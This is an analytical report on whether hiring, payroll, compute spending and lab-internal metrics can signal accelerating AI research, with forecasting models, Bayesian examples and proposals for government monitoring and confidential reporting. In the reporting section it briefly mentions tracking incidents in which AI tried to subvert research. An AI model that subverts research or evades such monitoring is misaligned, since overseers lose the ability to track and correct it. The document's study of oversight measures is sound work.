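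Revelio identifies companies that have adopted AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it into the business. Headcount at these companies grew 27% more than at other companies, with a difference of 31% for senior staff and only 6% for junior staff. If AI tools were directly replacing junior staff on a large scale, the adopters should have been the first to employ fewer of them. However, these companies were already growing faster before they adopted AI, which may hide some replacement.

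The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures, presents groups such as young workers in AI-exposed jobs as a possible leading indicator of employment in the wider economy. That is a reasonable hope, since employers can most easily cut back by not hiring beginners, but it concerns the spread of AI through the economy rather than the pace of AI research.

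Hiring is only loosely linked to the pace of AI research. An employer who believes in 2026 that AI will do junior analysts' work by 2028 may stop hiring them that year, even if AI has already stopped improving. Another employer may take years to change its hiring, however fast the models improve.

The shortfall's growth over time fits this. It was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after the release of ChatGPT, an average of almost half a percentage point a month. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, using a different method.) Over the next 11 months the shortfall grew by four points, or slightly more than a third of a point a month. Models became far more capable in that period, especially at programming, and the shortfall grew a little more slowly than before.

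## What the signals add to AI forecasts and government monitoring

Forecasting AI progress from jobs and headcount figures requires a model of how research labor produces better AI. AI forecasters have adapted a model that economists developed for research in general.

### From researchers to better software

Economists call the model a research production function:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \theta \times L^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

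*A* is the efficiency of AI software. If it doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power for the same result. *L* is research labor, and θ sets the scale. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

For *A* to grow at a constant rate, the help from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty. That happens when λ times the growth of *L* equals β times the growth of *A*, so in the long run:

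$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of } L$$

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1.6, values made up for illustration. If research labor grows 40% a year, software efficiency grows 20% a year. Suddenly doubling the research staff would raise efficiency growth to 35% a year at once. But as software improves, fewer easy improvements remain, so about half of that increase in the growth rate would disappear within a year and a half. Eventually *A* would again grow 20% a year, but it would be 41% higher than without the doubling.

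A research staff that grows at a constant rate corresponds to steady AI progress rather than acceleration. A lasting acceleration requires either faster growth in research labor or a change in λ or β, and headcount data can't show whether λ or β has changed.

The AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, forecasts how soon AI will automate AI research by modeling human labor and computing together. GATE, a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, covers the feedback between AI development and the wider economy. Chan and colleagues cite both, along with a critique by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found problems in the data and the models.

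### When some of the researchers are software

The *L* in the equation used to be close to a count of people. With AI agents, it becomes:

$$L = H + q \times N$$

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. If an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's, research labor grew by at least 19% in those months, even if no one was hired. If it is worth half, the increase was at least 70%.

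Nobody has measured *q* well, and it may fall as the number of agents grows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own staff, found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

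If AI did all the research, the number of AI workers would depend on the supply of chips, *C*, and on how efficiently the software used them. Research labor would then be proportional to *A* × *C*, and human headcount would drop out of the equation. As long as β is larger than λ, the long-run result becomes:

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta - \lambda} \times \text{growth of } C$$

With the invented values, software efficiency would grow as fast as the supply of chips. If β were smaller than λ, each improvement would produce more than enough extra labor to make the next one, and growth would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of chips. Forecasters disagree about which case is realistic. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have explored whether software alone could drive ever faster progress, while Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI research on its own probably won't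 speed up AI progress.

Experiments also need chips, no matter who designs the experiments. If researchers and chips matter equally and can partly replace each other, the average of their growth rates replaces the growth of *L* in the original result. With research labor growing at 40% and computing at 100%, *A* grows at 35% instead of 20%. But if neither can replace the other, the scarcer one limits progress, and a lab that is short of chips gains almost nothing by hiring.

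These assumptions lead to very different estimates of how much progress would speed up if staff worked faster. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares three assumptions. The last column below applies each one to a lab whose staff work four times as fast, assuming that progress rises by a fixed percentage for each 1% rise in staff speed.

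| Estimate | Speed-up of staff needed to double AI progress | Progress if staff work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | About 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |

Redwood Research doubts Anthropic's figure and thinks a 40-fold speed-up would much more than double the rate of progress. Even with more precise counts of researchers, two forecasters could therefore accept the same measurement of productivity inside a lab and still disagree on whether AI progress had sped up by 30% or 80%.

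### How far one signal should move a forecast

A forecaster can also skip the production function and ask how often a signal appears with and without acceleration. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will accelerate next year. She then sees a jump in lab hiring, which she would expect 60% of the time if acceleration were coming and 40% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. She converts her 20% into odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplies:

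$$0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375 \qquad \frac{0.375}{1 + 0.375} \approx 27\%$$

If hiring had not jumped, the ratio would have been 40/60, and her forecast would have fallen to 14%.

Lab hiring, researchers' moves and Bay Area jobs are not independent signals, because a rise in investment can increase all of them. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the forecast to about 46%. Suppose instead that an investment boom occurs 62.5% of the time when acceleration is coming and 37.5% of the time when it isn't, and that each signal appears 90% of the time in a boom and 10% of the time otherwise, whether or not AI is accelerating. Each signal alone still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but all three together raise the forecast only to 29%. The forecaster would reach the same figure if she knew for certain that there was a boom, and newspapers already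 report investment booms.

The 60% and 40% are guesses, since there have been too few technology booms to estimate them. If the true figures were 70% and 30%, one signal would raise the forecast to 37%. If they were equal, the signal would not change it. Computer science enrollment is an even less reliable signal, because it rose with AI progress until 2024 and fell afterwards. A forecaster who thinks enrollment is as likely to drop with faster AI progress as without it should give a drop a likelihood ratio of one, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

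### Measuring the research directly

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. Two frontier labs have published such evidence since September 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, explains how the company built the first measure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model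 graded each type on Epoch AI's scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous.

Part of the dramatic increase could come from how the scale works. Suppose AI does 75% of the work on many similar tasks, and the grader counts a task as "led" by AI at 80%. A small improvement would move all those tasks over the threshold at once, and the index would jump even though AI's share of each task had barely changed. Claude is also grading work done by Claude. If AI leads a quarter of the work, research isn't necessarily a quarter faster, since people may spend the time they save checking the results.

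OpenAI measures whether its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Performance varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running finished models). These rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement.

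Spending on agents is easier to count. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. No headcount series could have shown a fourfold change in about two months. But spending is an input, and it rises not only when agents are useful but also when researchers run them wastefully or the company has more chips. OpenAI similarly notes that each researcher ran a record number of experiments in August, but that the available computing had also grown a great deal since 2025.

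People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This may change. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

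Staff data are slow and indirect compared with these measures, but outsiders can collect them without a lab's permission. They are more useful when broken down by role. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical implementation. Total headcount, which more than doubled, did not show this shift. The shift is roughly what one would expect if AI automated coding before the choice of experiments, but a maturing company might also hire more senior people for other reasons.

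### Capital share and other lagging measures

Headcount is one of 14 metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues. Another is the capital share of research spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100$$

If AI takes over work that people used to do at a lab, the share of the lab's budget spent on computing should rise and the share spent on salaries should fall. Companies already keep the accounts, so they can calculate the computing share with little effort. But that share also rises when a lab starts a larger training run, when chips become more expensive or when staff waste computing time.

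Anthropic's public accounts show how much the capital share depends on whether stock-based pay is counted. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about $9 billion on computing and $3.15 billion on personnel, including the chips and staff that serve customers. Computing made up 74% of that total, or 88% if the $1.9 billion or more of stock-based pay is left out. A rising stock price could therefore lower the capital share by increasing stock-based pay, even in a year when AI took over much of the research.

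Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of computing use. If a lab's own agents use a growing share of its computing relative to its customers, automation is a better explanation than ordinary growth. They also propose tracking how much less computing developers need each year to reach a given test score, which is close to measuring *A* itself. Even this measure depends on the size of the training run. By one estimate they cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

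They concede that many of their metrics lag behind automation. AI's scores on tests of research skills could give earlier warning, but it is hard to infer from them what AI will do in a working lab.

Their metrics could also miss the most important change, a sharp acceleration in progress. If AI does half of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project runs twice as fast. At 55% it runs 2.2 times as fast, at 90% ten times and at 95% twenty times. A five-point rise in AI's share adds 11% to the speed if the share starts at 50% and doubles the speed if it starts at 90%, but the published number rises by only five points in both cases.

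*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accepts that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It still favors collecting better indicators, because the existing evidence is insufficient and comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. The labs' recent publications are more detailed but still voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things.

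### Would staff data have corrected past forecasts?

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
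| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
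| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd blames his forecasting errors on two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

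Human-capital data could have helped only with the first mistake, and the signals available in August 2025, when Todd made his formal forecasts, were mixed. OpenAI's headcount was roughly doubling each year and the share of job postings that mentioned AI was rising, which suggested that the boom would continue. But Anthropic's headcount was growing more slowly than in 2023, and the net flow of AI researchers into the United States had fallen steeply. Enrollment in computing still looked healthy, but within months it would have been misleading.

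Even a reader who had picked out only the favorable signals would have gained little. If she gave the faster trend a 50% chance, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should have raised that to 60%. Her forecasts would then have been slightly more than halfway from the slower trend to the faster one, and still too low.

The misreading of test scores was an arithmetic error, so counting researchers could not have corrected it. A count could not have predicted the mathematics results either, because the same researchers might have been working on video generation. Forecasters mostly did well on the questions closest to the labor market. They correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

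Revenue was a better guide, though it can also mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total. If two companies with revenues of $9 billion and $1 billion grow threefold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated. The combined headcount of labs growing at different steady rates also appears to accelerate.

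### Matching signals to decisions

A signal too weak to improve a forecast much can still be worth acting on if action is cheap. In the simplest case, a government should prepare for an event when:

$$\text{probability of the event} > \frac{\text{cost of preparing}}{\text{loss avoided if it happens}}$$

If a retraining scheme costs $25 million to set up and would save $100 million if AI spreads faster, it is worth funding when the probability of faster spread is above 25%. A signal that raises that probability from 20% to 27% changes the decision. If the scheme costs $50 million, the threshold is 50%, and the same signal doesn't change the decision.

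The right signal also depends on what the decision is about, which is often not AI acceleration.

| Decision | Time to take effect | Most useful signals | What they track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-worker visas | About a year | How fast employers fill the cap, starting pay | Technology boom |
| University places | Four years or more | Enrollment by year of study, teaching vacancies | Future supply of graduates |
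| Retraining | Months to a few years | Payroll records by age and occupation, local job postings | Diffusion |
| Oversight of frontier labs | Weeks to months | AI's share of research, use of computing | AI R and D automation |

Visa officials should give more weight to pay than to the number of arrivals, which their own rules can change.

The hardest decision is how many university places to fund, since a place funded in 2027 produces a graduate in 2031 at the earliest. The cobweb model suggests that current graduate pay alone is a poor reason to expand or cut a subject. Paying for teachers who can cover both computing and statistics would be safer than funding only one of the subjects, because students have moved quickly between them.

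Employment responds slowly to AI progress, which is an advantage for retraining. Officials need to know which jobs are changing and where, and monthly payroll records show this fairly directly. Officials can help a 23-year-old who can't find work without knowing whether AI caused the change, though the cause matters for deciding what to teach her.

Overseeing the labs requires information from inside them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, computing use by Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analyzed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A regulator that tracked only the restricted model would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though total computing use had hardly changed. It could not have detected the drop or the shift to other models from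 researcher headcount.

### What agencies already collect

The US government already has much of the staffing data. Employers report each worker's pay to state agencies every quarter for unemployment insurance, and Akcigit and colleagues used records of this kind to follow AI researchers. Those reports could show how fast a lab's payroll is growing, but most don't record occupations. The Labor Department publishes the applications, including job titles and wages, that employers file before sponsoring H-1B workers. The Census Bureau surveys companies about their research spending and staff under strict confidentiality, but the results take well over a year to appear.

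An agency could therefore learn a lot by linking and releasing existing records faster. But it would still miss the work of AI agents, which does not appear on payrolls.

Existing laws on AI cover only part of this gap. According to Chan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing use. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these descriptions don't give agencies a regular count to track. OpenAI says it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

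### Reporting in confidence

Companies are often least willing to publish the most informative numbers. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to people who had seen it.

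Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They think the best candidates for this reporting are the capital share, the division of computing, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tried to subvert research.

Industry totals don't protect companies' secrets well when there are so few companies. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Averages can also hide one lab getting far ahead of the others, which is what a government most wants to notice. If AI leads 60% of the research at one lab and 10% at three others, the average is 22.5%, the same as if all four were at 22.5%. The agency would therefore need each company's figures, even if it published only the average.

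Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. The evaluators could check the numbers directly, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it at any time. A legal requirement would also cover Anthropic's competitors.

Collecting this data can also intrude on employees' privacy. One proposed metric relies on software that monitors researchers' screens and an AI system that sorts their work into categories. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting only averages and medians across all researchers, which protects individuals far better in a team of 500 than in a team of four. Tracking researchers across borders is a more serious problem, because a government file on named foreign scientists could drive away the people it is meant to count. Forecasters need only the number of departures from each country.

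### How companies could distort the numbers

Once a number can trigger regulation, companies have a reason to influence it. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab might understate how much research it has automated for fear of government intervention. A lab raising money has a reason to overstate it.

A company could change these figures without lying. Suppose it reports ten research tasks, of which AI leads two, for a share of 20%. If it divides each of those two into five smaller tasks, AI now leads ten of 18, or 56%, although nobody works any differently. It could just as easily lower the share by merging AI-led tasks. A lab could reduce its researcher headcount by renaming some researchers as product engineers or employing them through a contractor, and it could change its capital share by booking the cost of its coding agents under customer service.

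Staff surveys are vulnerable in a different way, because the answers depend on whom a company asks and how. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had partly relied on to assess its own risks. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

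An agency can make such distortions harder by drawing the sample of tasks itself and by weighting each task by the hours it used to take, so that splitting a task doesn't change the result. It can also compare figures that would be hard for a company to falsify consistently. For example, if a lab reported little automation while its agents' computing use grew tenfold and its research payroll stayed flat, the agency could ask it to explain the discrepancy. These checks work best if reporting starts before any rule depends on the figures, because companies then have less reason to manipulate the early baseline.
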